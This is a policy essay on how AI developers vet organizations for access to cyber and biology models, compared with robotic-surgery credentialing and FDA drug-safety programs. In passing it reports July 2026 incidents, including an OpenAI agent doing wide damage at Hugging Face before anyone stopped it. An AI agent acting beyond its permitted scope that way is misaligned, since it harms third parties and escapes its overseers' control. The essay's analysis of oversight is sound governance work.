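Members must also let Anthropic keep records of what they do. For Mythos models the default is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Companies that already have zero data retention, an exemption under which Anthropic stores none of their traffic, can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the records stay on the customer's infrastructure and are monitored automatically there.

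Anthropic turns away business over this condition. By default, the program requires that people can review the automatic safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such reviews, so for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. Anthropic doesn't store these customers' traffic, and the most likely explanation for admitting them anyway is that it has already decided to trust them on other grounds. If something goes wrong at one of these customers, Anthropic will have to rely on the customer's logs.

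### What counts as proof

For Defense Access, an organization proves who it is, describes its security work and signs. Anthropic starts requiring evidence about the organization itself at Red Team Access, and the evidence it accepts depends on the kind of applicant.

A company with its own red team must show that it has a security program. It can do this with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, or a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead point to a security obligation that applies to their sector. These options differ greatly as evidence. Outside examiners issue the certificate and the SOC 2 report, whereas the company writes its own annual report, although it may have to answer to investors for false statements.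 A bug bounty shows that a company is willing to hear about its flaws, while a legal obligation shows only what the company is supposed to do.

A testing firm doesn't have to prove that it has a security program. It can qualify with an accreditation for security testing, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), the right to assign numbers in the public catalog of known flaws, or one recent credit in that catalog for finding a flaw. The credit is evidence of skill, but not of whether the firm collects testers' laptops when they leave. A smaller firm without any of these qualifications can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and either a recent client reference or a report with the confidential parts removed. Government red teams don't have to prove that they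 have a security program either, but they must show skill and confirm that someone in authority approves each test.

Anthropic asks only one kind of Red Team applicant for evidence of a security program, and that applicant can provide it without any outside examination. The list makes more sense as mainly a check on identity and purpose, meant to establish that the applicant really does this work for a living. To judge the applicant's processes, Anthropic relies mostly on the attestations that every kind of applicant has to make.

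### A bank applies

Suppose a mid-sized bank has an in-house red team of nine employees and one contractor from a testing firm. The team wants to know whether a thief who got into the bank's website could reach its payment system. Finding out involves writing exploits, so the bank needs Red Team Access. It doesn't qualify for Specialized Access because, although it connects to the system that moves money between banks, it has no authority to attack that system.

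An administrator of the bank's Claude account submits one application for the whole organization. They provide the bank's legal name, address and registration number and prove their own identity. Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply for themselves, so the contractor cannot take one of the bank's places.

As evidence of its security program, the bank attaches a SOC 2 Type II report. The report covers the online-banking platform, but the red team works in a separate laboratory that the accountant never visited. Anthropic's list does not specify which systems the report must cover. The bank also gives the team's name, leader and approximate size, confirms that the chief information officer approves every test in advance, and links to two testers' certificates. If the bank applies as an operator of critical infrastructure, it must also provide its listing in the sector's registry.

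Somebody at the bank then has to sign a statement that the six controls are in place. The human resources department knows about background checks, the IT department knows about devices, and only the red team knows what its laboratory machines can reach. The head of security asks around and learns that two testers sometimes run their tools on personal laptops at home. The bank gives them company machines and signs a week later. A less careful bank would have signed on the first day without asking anybody, and Anthropic would have received the same statement.

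While the bank waits for Anthropic to approve its full application, it can have Defense Access if it qualifies for that tier. After approval, the bank has to create a separate workspace in the Claude Console, where companies manage their software's access to the models, because the program won't run in the default one. Every administrator of the account counts toward the limit of 75 people, so nine testers and six administrators fill 15 places. If the total passed 75, every workspace would lose its access until the bank removed someone.

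The bank has also just attested that it replaces its keys every seven days, but the Console requires Red Team customers to turn keys off altogether. A script the team runs at night signs in with a key, so it cannot use the new workspace until somebody rewrites it. The attestation hardly matters on this point because the software imposes a stricter rule. But the Console would not show that a tester had gone back to using a personal laptop for other parts of the job.

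### Customers who get results without the model

Anthropic's approval covers security work on an organization's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, but not work for customers. A security company that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval for each service it offers. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the company's staff operate the model, review the results and deliver finished work to the client, who never writes a prompt or sees raw output. Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model, who the security contact is and which company officer signs off. It expects to decide in about a week.

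Anthropic will also consider defensive products that don't let customers steer the model, as long as it can retain the data. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves. It reasons that direct access is the most dangerous because a malicious user can try to push the model toward harm. Someone who can receive only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do so.

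This reasoning also suggests an alternative to the access gate. Since August, companies on Claude's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos scans through Claude Security, which is now in public beta and uses Mythos 5.2. The customer chooses code it owns and gets back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, each of which a person must approve. A hospital like Hospital B, with its one shared login, could get much of the benefit this way without being able to ask the model for an attack, though it would still have to guard the list of flaws. For an organization that mainly wants to repair its own software, controlling the model's output may work better than inspecting the organization.

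### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as sorting vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits. It extends the reduced refusals to stronger models and adds models built for cybersecurity, though access to the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

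An organization applies through its OpenAI representative or a form. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona may then ask for proof that the business is real (a "know your business" check), and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. OpenAI does not give its standard for suitability on that page. Its *Request Daybreak Access* adds that applicants must be willing to provide more information before and after they get access, so OpenAI may examine some of them more closely than its pages indicate.

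Organizations with Daybreak Red must enforce single sign-on wherever they use it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts software requests only from approved network addresses by default, so a stolen key is of little use on other networks. Daybreak is off by default, and an owner has to turn it on for particular people or projects. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, and since October 1 they have needed a physical security key to keep it. Until December 15, OpenAI is stricter on this point with individuals than Anthropic is with companies that have Defense Access.

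OpenAI, which restricts Daybreak to internal work, puts more of the consequences in the contract. The terms appear in English on OpenAI's Romanian page *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, which predates the program's current name. The customer guarantees that its answers are true, promises to report changes, and accepts responsibility for everything done with its approved logins and keys. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorized use. If use that breaks the terms harms a third party, the customer must indemnify OpenAI for what it has to pay, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

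An unlimited indemnity gives a company a strong reason to check before it signs, without OpenAI having to inspect anything. It works best on large companies with lawyers and assets, because a small firm that couldn't pay a large claim has less to lose. The duty to report suspicious use only helps if the organization looks at its logs, since otherwise it won't suspect anything. Under terms like these, Memorial Healthcare System would have had nothing to report during the year when nobody there noticed that an old login was being misused.

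### Biology

OpenAI's biology programs have the most to say about people. The company offers its general models with fewer restrictions to vetted life-science organizations, whose obligations appear in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant ticks boxes to guarantee that it has:

- misconduct policies and ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insider risk, for example regular reviews of who has access, splitting up powerful roles so that nobody holds all of them, and background checks where appropriate
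- a named person responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing use of the program.

It must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorized access or breach of the terms. The indemnity is almost the same as in the cybersecurity program.

These are OpenAI's most searching questions, and they come close to covering safety culture. They make sense for biology, because the people who can reach the materials and equipment are mostly staff. A laboratory technician who sees a colleague ordering something strange needs somewhere to report it, and login controls don't provide that. But as far as the published terms show, OpenAI accepts a ticked box as the answer, so an anonymous hotline that nobody trusts satisfies the condition as well as one that people use.

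OpenAI sets similar conditions for GPT-Rosalind, its specialized biology models. OpenAI's *Request access* requires misconduct reporting, controls on insider risk and a person accountable for safety. Organizations must also give access only to people with an approved need, and remove it promptly when the need ends. Hospital B fails that last requirement, but its IT director could pass it by clicking "I certify". OpenAI does check the applicant's government ID and some basic business information.

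OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, last updated in November, describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind. Discovery is for everyday science, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization with Discovery needs a further review to move up. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, even though Research has the stronger models, which suggests that it treats vetting and monitoring as partial substitutes. That is reasonable if the vetting is good, but where the vetting consists largely of the applicant's own statements, OpenAI is giving up some of its ability to see misuse and relying on the applicant's promise instead.

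Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's page on the model describes the participants as vetted organizations but gives no vetting criteria. Biologists need this separate program because the cybersecurity program leaves the biology safeguards in place at every tier.

### How the companies check each requirement

The table sorts the published requirements by how the developer learns whether an organization meets them. "Attested" includes promises in a contract. "Product" means that the developer's software enforces the requirement or the customer has to meet it in the software's settings.

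| Requirement | Program | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Anthropic cyber, all tiers | Attested |
| Company accounts and organization-controlled devices | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized | Attested |
| Outbound network controls | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized | Attested |
| Background checks | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized | Attested |
| Single sign-on and malware protection | Anthropic Specialized | Attested |
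| Approval of each test in advance | Anthropic Red Team, in-house and government teams | Attested |
| Staff review of all work for clients | Anthropic managed services | Attested |
| Authorized internal work only, unless separately approved | Anthropic cyber, Daybreak | Attested |
| Immediate notice of suspected unauthorized use | OpenAI cyber terms | Attested |
| Misconduct policies and reporting channels | OpenAI biology, GPT-Rosalind | Attested |
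| Insider-risk controls | OpenAI biology, GPT-Rosalind | Attested |
| Named person responsible for oversight | OpenAI biology, GPT-Rosalind | Attested |
| Notice of suspected misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI biology | Attested |
| Access by need, with prompt removal | GPT-Rosalind | Attested |
| Identity of the applicant and the business | Anthropic cyber, Daybreak, GPT-Rosalind | Outside document |
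| Existence of a security program | Anthropic Red Team, in-house teams | Outside document, or the company's own annual report |
| Testing skill or professional standing | Anthropic Red Team | Outside document, or a redacted report by the team |
| Critical-infrastructure status | Anthropic Red Team, where relevant | Outside document |
| Authority to test critical systems | Anthropic Specialized | Document of an unspecified kind |
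| Short-lived keys or none | Anthropic cyber, all tiers | Product |
| Limit of 75 or 25 users | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized | Product |
| Access only for chosen roles, workspaces or projects | Anthropic cyber, Daybreak | Product |
| Data retention, unless exempt | Anthropic cyber | Product |
| Single sign-on | Daybreak Red | Product |
| Requests only from approved network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber | Product |
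| Physical security key | Daybreak Blue, individuals | Product |

Fourteen of the 26 requirements rest on the applicant's word, five on a document and seven on the product. Splitting or merging rows would change those numbers, but audits would still be nearly absent. No row requires an outsider to examine how the applicant handles the model. The closest is the SOC 2 Type II report, which is one of several options in a single row and may cover a different part of the company. Anthropic's in-depth reviews for Specialized Access and OpenAI's suitability checks may go further than the published conditions. Under those conditions, though, developers in late 2026 ask about operational maturity but mostly rely on the applicant's own answers.

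The product checks are the strongest of the three kinds because they operate all the time. A key set to expire after seven days will expire even on a holiday or during a staff shortage. But a developer can build such checks only for things that pass through its own systems, which in practice means logins, keys, network addresses and user counts. These checks mainly stop outsiders who steal access. For dishonest insiders, the developer relies on what the applicant says about its background checks and reporting channels, and on whatever the developer's own monitoring catches.

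The conditions address accidents with agents least. Applicants attest to outbound network controls and advance approval of tests, which both help confine an agent. But neither company's published conditions require a customer to show that someone reads the logs while an agent works, or that staff have practiced stopping one. Those were among the weak points in the July 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Anthropic has already written a rule of this kind for outside testers of its unreleased models.

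AI companies could use their products to check some of the requirements that customers now only attest to meeting. Anthropic is already doing this with keys in Defense Access, which the Console will stop accepting from December 15. Single sign-on could follow, since Anthropic accepts an attestation for it while OpenAI has customers enforce it in the workspace. But a developer's systems can't show whether an organization runs background checks, how it handles laptops, or whether its staff would report a colleague. To learn about those, the developer would have to inspect the organization or rely on an outsider who had.

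## What has the credentialing of robotic surgeons achieved?

For more than twenty years, hospitals have had to decide which of their surgeons may use the da Vinci System, a surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments that enter the patient through small cuts. A surgeon who has not learned to use the robot can do serious harm even when it works perfectly.

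In the United States, three parties share the job of preventing that. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the device for sale. According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, it also makes sure that manufacturers run adequate training programs but does not accredit or supervise physicians' training. The manufacturer trains surgeons on its machine, and the hospital decides who may operate with it.

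The hospital's decision consists of credentialing, which verifies a surgeon's education, training and license, and privileging, which authorizes that surgeon to do particular operations. Many people use "credentialing" to mean both. *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery* (Fox, 2025) reports that the surgeon Alisa Coker compared credentialing to the key to the garage and privileging to the key to a particular car.

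In this comparison, Intuitive corresponds to the AI developer and the hospital to the deployer. The hospital runs the credentialing process, which tests the surgeon, and how strictly it does so depends on its own operational maturity.

### From the simulator to independent practice

The details vary, but a surgeon usually goes through these steps:

1. The hospital asks for experience with the same operation done without a robot. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* gives a typical requirement of 20 open or laparoscopic (keyhole) operations in the past 12 months, with acceptable results.
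2. The surgeon takes a course and practices on a simulator, and sometimes on animals.
3. The surgeon watches robotic operations and assists beside the patient. Harris, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery*, propose at least ten cases as an assistant.
4. The surgeon operates while a proctor, who is an experienced robotic surgeon, watches. At Stony Brook Medicine, the proctor fills in a rating form, and the surgeon needs at least a 3 in every category to become independent.
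5. The surgeon operates without a proctor, starting with simple cases.
6. To keep the privilege, the surgeon does a minimum number of robotic operations each year, and the hospital reviews the results. Guidelines from AAGL, a society of gynecologic surgeons, recommend training only surgeons who do at least 20 major cases a year, according to *Flight plan for robotic surgery credentialing* (2014).

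Hospitals' requirements vary widely. The policies of 42 US hospitals, compared around 2020, required an average of about three supervised cases, with a range of one to ten. Thirty-four had rules for keeping the privilege, with a yearly minimum that averaged about seven cases and ranged from one to 15. Only 11 limited how long a surgeon could go between robotic operations, and few described any continuing check on the surgeon's performance or the patients' results.

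Three cases is far fewer than a surgeon needs to become proficient in robotic surgery. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 150 to 250 cases for proficiency in prostate removal and about 91 for mastery of hysterectomy. A surgeon who did only seven prostate removals a year would need about 21 years to reach 150. Surgeons injure a blood vessel in roughly 1 to 2% of robotic prostate removals, disproportionately in their first 50 cases. The share of senior gynecologic surgeons who believed that independence takes more than 20 cases rose from 29% in 2013 to 70% in 2021, though most still reported needing a proctor for only one to five cases.

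Requiring 150 supervised cases would be impractical for hospitals, because few surgeons would ever finish and proctors would do little else. A higher yearly minimum also reduces the number of surgeons each robot can support. Harris and colleagues estimate that a robot used on weekdays handles about 375 cases a year, enough for 18 surgeons at 20 cases each or 53 at seven each. Some learning on patients is therefore unavoidable, and hospitals are left to choose which patients surgeons operate on first and who supervises them. They have little evidence to guide those choices. For robotic heart bypass surgery, *The Learning Curve of Robotic Coronary Arterial Bypass Surgery* notes that recommended case minimums are based on expert opinion and on measures other than patients' results.

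### Testing skill instead of counting cases

A hospital could test a surgeon's skill rather than count operations. In the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery course, for example, trainees must match a benchmark based on the performance of 30 experts before they finish. In *Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum* (2020), Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues randomly assigned 123 trainees at 12 teaching institutes to one of three versions of the course or to whatever robotic training their institution already offered. Afterwards the trainees used a real robot to tie knots, sew and cut on bird tissue. Raters who did not know which training each person had received scored videos of these tasks.

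The 99 participants who finished were 32 to 40% faster than before, depending on the group, and made 47 to 55% fewer errors. But the groups did not differ significantly in either time (p = 0.55) or errors (p = 0.59), so the new course did no better than local training in the main comparison. Satava and colleagues still report better performance from the course, based on a further analysis of 84 participants that adjusted for differences in experience and found advantages in some subgroups. For instance, residents and fellows who had trained on a physical model made fewer errors than those with local training.

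The result is less damning than it may look, because almost all the local programs used some of Intuitive's own curriculum. The trial compared two kinds of training, so it does not show what happens without any. It also did not measure whether patients did better, because nobody tracked the trainees' work in the operating room. Intuitive paid for the trial but did not help design it.

For anyone building an access gate, the scoring is probably more useful than the main result. The raters scored each video with a checklist of specific errors and with a general rating scale called GEARS. Agreement between raters was 0.82 to 0.97 on the checklist, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 to 0.67 on GEARS, although they had practiced together beforehand. Harris and colleagues describe GEARS as the most widely validated tool of its kind, and their proposed pathway uses it. If general ratings are this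 unreliable, whether a surgeon passes may depend on who the proctor is.

The same problem would arise with organizations. Two assessors who count the working accounts that still belong to former employees should get the same number, but they may well disagree if each has to grade "access management" from 1 to 5. Agreement is not enough, though, because both assessors could be counting something that has no bearing on safety.

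Surgeons have been moving toward specific tests. *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing* (Stefanidis, Huffman and colleagues, 2020) lists 76 items that experts agreed on, including that hospitals should grant privileges based on video review and clearly defined benchmarks.

### Deaths and injuries

If credentialing works, patients should come to less harm. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) wrote software to read the reports about surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, over a period with more than 1.7 million robotic operations. The combined rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onward.

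Heart, chest, and head and neck surgery had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic operations, about nine times the rate of 5.7 in gynecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because operations in the first group are harder and the surgeons have less practice with the robot. The second explanation would support requiring surgeons to do a minimum number of robotic operations, but the reports are not enough to separate it from the first.

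A flat injury rate doesn't show that credentialing failed, either, because reporting habits changed over the period and the database is incomplete. Hospitals' own studies found about six times as many malfunctions per operation as the database recorded. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of the reports, and mistakes by staff are less likely to reach the FDA than broken instruments are. Of 410 injury reports filed through 2012, 62% involved a malfunction and only 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. Malpractice suits show almost the opposite pattern. Keenan and colleagues describe 61 US cases in which plaintiffs mostly alleged human error, most often negligent surgery. Since FDA reports overrepresent malfunctions and lawsuits overrepresent human error, neither source can give the true proportions.

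Often the machine and the team both contribute to an injury. In one case, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to a conventional operation. The procedure ran very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues list inadequate training in troubleshooting among the causes, and a surgeon with three supervised cases has probably never seen the robot break down.

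None of these reports describes how the surgeon got permission to operate. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) says there are no data linking credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. A randomized trial would be hard to run, because few hospitals would let half their surgeons skip the process. But the rules vary so much that researchers could compare patients' outcomes at hospitals that require one supervised case with those at hospitals that require ten. Until someone does this, I would treat the benefit of credentialing as plausible but unproven.

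### *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), a majority opinion of the Washington State Supreme Court, describes an operation that went wrong after a hospital had credentialed the surgeon to use a surgical robot. Scott Bildsten, a urologist, had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery. Harrison Medical Center let him use the da Vinci robot alone after two supervised cases, the number in Intuitive's own training. Another hospital in the state required three supervised cases, and a third hospital required four.

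In September 2008, Bildsten operated on Fred Taylor, his first patient without a proctor. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, and he had already had three such operations. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. During the operation Taylor's rectal wall tore. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

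The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled. Intuitive went to trial and won when the jury found that it had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. In 2017 the Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a retrial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. A manufacturer can normally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who passes the warning on. Owens reasoned that a doctor has no such role toward a hospital. The hospital is itself a "gatekeeper" because it decides which surgeons may use the robot, and it needs to know the risks to decide how strict to be. The court also applied strict liability to this duty, so a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness if the warnings were inadequate.

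Harrison had counted Bildsten's supervised cases, but the count didn't show which patients he would choose next. The hospital could have restricted new robotic surgeons to thinner patients with no earlier abdominal surgery if it had received Intuitive's warnings. It might not have done so, since Bildsten had the warnings and operated anyway.

The ruling makes more parties answerable but doesn't settle how much each should pay. The court accepted that Bildsten's negligence might be a superseding cause, which would end Intuitive's liability altogether. Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but thought only the hospital could sue over a failure to do so. Defense lawyers disliked the decision. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called it an unwarranted expansion, and the law firm Morrison Foerster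 expected few other states to follow it.

*Taylor* is a ruling on one state's product-liability law and does not address AI. Its reasoning suggests that a developer should warn the people who control access to a model inside an organization, and not just the engineers who use it, about how the model fails. It gives much less support to the idea that a developer should inspect its customers. The court did not consider whether Intuitive should have refused to supply a hospital that had a two-case rule. It also did not decide whether Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons, because Taylor's widow did not pursue that claim on appeal.

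### Insurers and national standards

Concern about liability can lead a hospital to set rules for credentialing robotic surgeons when concern about safety has not. At Johns Hopkins, according to Fox, leaders rejected Coker's first robotic credentialing policy because they did not want more bureaucracy. A few years later, after plaintiffs' lawyers had begun asking about surgeons' training and privileges, the hospital's malpractice insurer said it would stop covering robotic operations unless the hospital had a credentialing policy, and the hospital adopted one. The insurer would have accepted a policy "of any type", however, so its demand did not ensure that the policy was a good one.

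Professional bodies are trying to improve the quality of credentialing. In 2026, Harris and colleagues found no universally accepted standard for robotic general surgery. In many places the manufacturer's certificate still dominates a surgeon's early training, which is a conflict of interest because the manufacturer gains when more surgeons qualify. Harris and colleagues propose independent credentialing bodies and a training program that covers the device, basic skills and supervised procedures, with an assessment at each stage and continuing review afterwards. The program would be the same for every brand of robot, but each specialty could set the number of cases it requires.

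Credentialing is at different stages elsewhere. The Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland set up a committee of national leads in December 2023, and the college's *Robotic Surgery Governance in Ireland* offers hospitals a guide to good practice. *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons expert consensus statements on a framework*, by Kim, Schumacher and colleagues, sets out a standardized national curriculum for US trainees in chest surgery. Each US hospital can still choose how many supervised cases to require.

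### How far the comparison holds

As with surgical robots, an AI tool that a regulator or developer finds acceptable in general will still be unsafe with people who haven't learned to use it. Skill with the old method isn't enough, just as Bildsten's experience of open surgery wasn't enough for robotic surgery. Harris and colleagues also describe senior surgeons who can't supervise trainees well because they are learning the robot at the same time. An organization receiving its first AI agents has the same problem, because nobody on its staff has seen one go wrong.

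But surgical credentialing deals almost entirely with accidents. A hospital has little reason to worry that a stranger will steal a surgeon's privileges and operate from another country. Robotic surgery therefore offers no evidence about whether requiring operational maturity helps prevent theft, which was the most important reason for the requirement in the earlier invented example.

The hospital is also judging its own staff. Surgeons bring in revenue, and a hospital that has bought an expensive robot wants it used. This is a reason to distrust a rule that each hospital writes and enforces for itself, though it doesn't prove that hospitals lower their standards for money. An AI deployer that vets its own users has a similar incentive, and so does a developer that earns more with every customer it admits.

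The scale of harm differs too. A surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient, and the hospital can suspend the surgeon before the next operation, which is partly why hospitals can tolerate a long learning curve. AI agents can do much wider damage before anyone stops them, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. An organization whose first serious mistake could be that large has to learn in a test environment and make sure it is sealed.

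Finally, AI models change much faster than surgical robots. 87.7% of UK surgical trainees supported renewing robotic credentials every five years, according to *Correction: Procedural robotic surgery training*. That interval is long even for robots, because Intuitive's 2024 model gives surgeons a sense of touch that its earlier ones lacked. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in less than eight months. A five-year credential earned on the first would still be valid for more than four years, even though the user might never have practiced with the new model.

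## What have drug-safety programs that certify hospitals and pharmacies achieved?

Under US law, manufacturers may supply some dangerous drugs only to hospitals or pharmacies that meet conditions the FDA has approved. Each hospital decides how many supervised operations a surgeon new to robotic surgery needs, but it can't opt out of the conditions for these drugs. The conditions are part of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a type of safety program that Congress created in 2007. REMS are the closest legal precedent for releasing a dangerous product only to organizations that have prepared for it.

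### How a REMS works

The FDA can order a REMS before it approves a drug, or years later, if it decides that the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. It considers, among other things, how many people are likely to take the drug, how serious their disease is and how long treatment lasts. The manufacturer designs the program, runs it and reports on whether it works, normally after 18 months, three years and seven years. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), a company that breaks the terms can be fined up to $250,000 per violation, and more if it continues to break them.

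Many early programs amounted to a leaflet for patients. Of the 199 that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2011, only 32 included the stricter conditions known as "elements to assure safe use". The FDA later stopped requiring a REMS for most leaflets, and by May 2023, 59 of the 63 remaining programs had such elements, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. The law allows six of them, which the FDA's *What's in a REMS?* illustrates:

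1. Prescribers need particular training, experience or certification.
2. Pharmacies or care settings need certification. They may have to train their staff and check before each sale that the prescriber is certified and the patient enrolled.
3. Only certain settings may give the drug, such as hospitals with the supplies and people to manage a particular reaction.
4. The pharmacy needs evidence of safe conditions, such as a negative pregnancy test, before it hands over the drug.
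5. Patients undergo monitoring, such as regular eye tests.
6. Patients join a registry, so that somebody can follow what happens to them.

The second and third elements come closest to testing operational maturity. The FDA can also have the manufacturer check that others are carrying them out, for instance by auditing the hospitals that use the drug.

The FDA may impose these elements only if it would otherwise refuse to approve the drug or take it off the market. Each element must address a specific serious risk named in the drug's labeling, without unduly burdening patients who need the drug. A REMS can therefore give patients access to a drug they otherwise couldn't get. Similarly, an AI developer can widen access by setting conditions on a model it would otherwise keep to itself. A developer has more to justify if it adds conditions to a model it would have released anyway.

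### CAR-T, from certification to repeal

CAR-T therapy treats some blood cancers with the patient's own immune cells. A laboratory alters the cells so that they attack the cancer, and the hospital returns them to the patient's blood. The altered cells can cause cytokine release syndrome, an immune reaction that starts with fever and can kill, which doctors treat with a drug called tocilizumab. They can also damage the nervous system.

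From the first approval in 2017, only certified hospitals and their associated clinics could give CAR-T. They had to train staff to handle these reactions and keep tocilizumab on site for immediate use. Patients had to stay near the treatment center for four weeks (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*).

These conditions fit the danger closely. OncLive's *FDA Removes REMS Programs for All Currently Approved CD19 and BCMA Directed* reports that the syndrome typically began on day four in patients treated outside clinical trials. If a patient develops a fever that night, it matters a great deal whether the antidote is in the building and whether the nurse knows what the fever means. An inspector can easily check whether the antidote is in stock.

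In June 2025 the FDA dropped the REMS for all six therapies that had one. The FDA (2025) gave three main reasons: doctors had established guidelines and long experience with both reactions, reports of the reactions had remained stable, and the warnings on the label could convey the risk. It also wanted to relieve hospitals of the paperwork and make the therapies easier to get, especially for rural patients. The new labels recommend that patients stay near a health care facility for two weeks, which is shorter than before, and the data on timing support this change. OncLive reports that 97% of the patients who developed the syndrome outside trials did so by day 15. Of the 15 later cases, 11 were mild or moderate, one was severe and three had no recorded grade.

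Specialists had pressed for the change. In 2023, the American Society for Transplantation and Cellular Therapy brought together more than 70 clinicians, regulators, accreditors and manufacturers to consider whether existing safeguards were enough, according to its *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025). The society's members know the reactions especially well, but they also bore the burden of the program.

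The evidence shows that certified hospitals had learned to manage the reactions to CAR-T therapy. It doesn't show that uncertified hospitals would manage them as well, because none had been allowed to try. We would expect stable reports whether certification had become unnecessary or was still working. The argument from experience is stronger, because a hospital that expects cytokine release syndrome in the first week has good reason to stock tocilizumab even if no one requires it. That argument applies best to hospitals that already give CAR-T, and less well to a rural hospital treating its first patient.

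Ending the certification requirement may not bring in many such hospitals. In *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025), the CLL Society welcomed the decision on behalf of leukemia patients but thought the immediate effect might be minimal, because the therapy is still expensive and complicated and few places offer it. If so, certification was keeping out few hospitals that could otherwise have taken part. The FDA also kept some ways to detect whether its decision was a mistake. Manufacturers must still report side effects and follow patients for 15 years, although the long studies look mainly for later cancers.

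### Certified prescribers and the wrong patients

The program for fast-acting fentanyl mainly required people to learn some facts and sign forms, while the CAR-T program required a great deal of hospitals before they could offer the treatment. Fast-acting fentanyl comes as sprays, lozenges and tablets that patients absorb mostly through the lining of the mouth. It is for sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who are already used to opioids, and a dose can stop the breathing of anyone who isn't. From March 2012, prescribers and pharmacies had to complete training and enroll, and patients had to sign an agreement saying they understood the risks.

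*Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy for transmucosal immediate-release* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the program, obtained under freedom-of-information law. In the manufacturers' surveys after a year, 87% of the prescribers who responded knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, above the 65% that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to count as adequate. But only about 6% of the prescribers contacted over five years answered before the surveys closed, and those who answered received $125.

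The FDA first asked for an analysis of insurance claims in August 2015, more than three years after the program began. In those claims, 12,916 of 25,322 patients receiving the drugs (51%) had no recent prescription showing that they were used to opioids. A later analysis put the share between 35% and 55%, depending on the product. The manufacturers' system for catching violations had not recorded any prescriptions to such patients, and Rollman and colleagues found no report of any prescriber losing access for inappropriate prescribing.

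The 51% may be too high, since some patients could have had opioids that did not appear in the claims, and the FDA later asked the manufacturers to validate their method. But even a tenth of that figure would be more than a thousand patients, and the system for catching violations found none of them.

One of the program's few revisions made the form easier to sign. Prescribers originally had to attest, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this and a related requirement restricted clinical judgment, the FDA replaced the attestation with a statement that the prescriber understood which patients count as tolerant. A doctor could then sign truthfully and still prescribe the drug to a patient who was not opioid tolerant.

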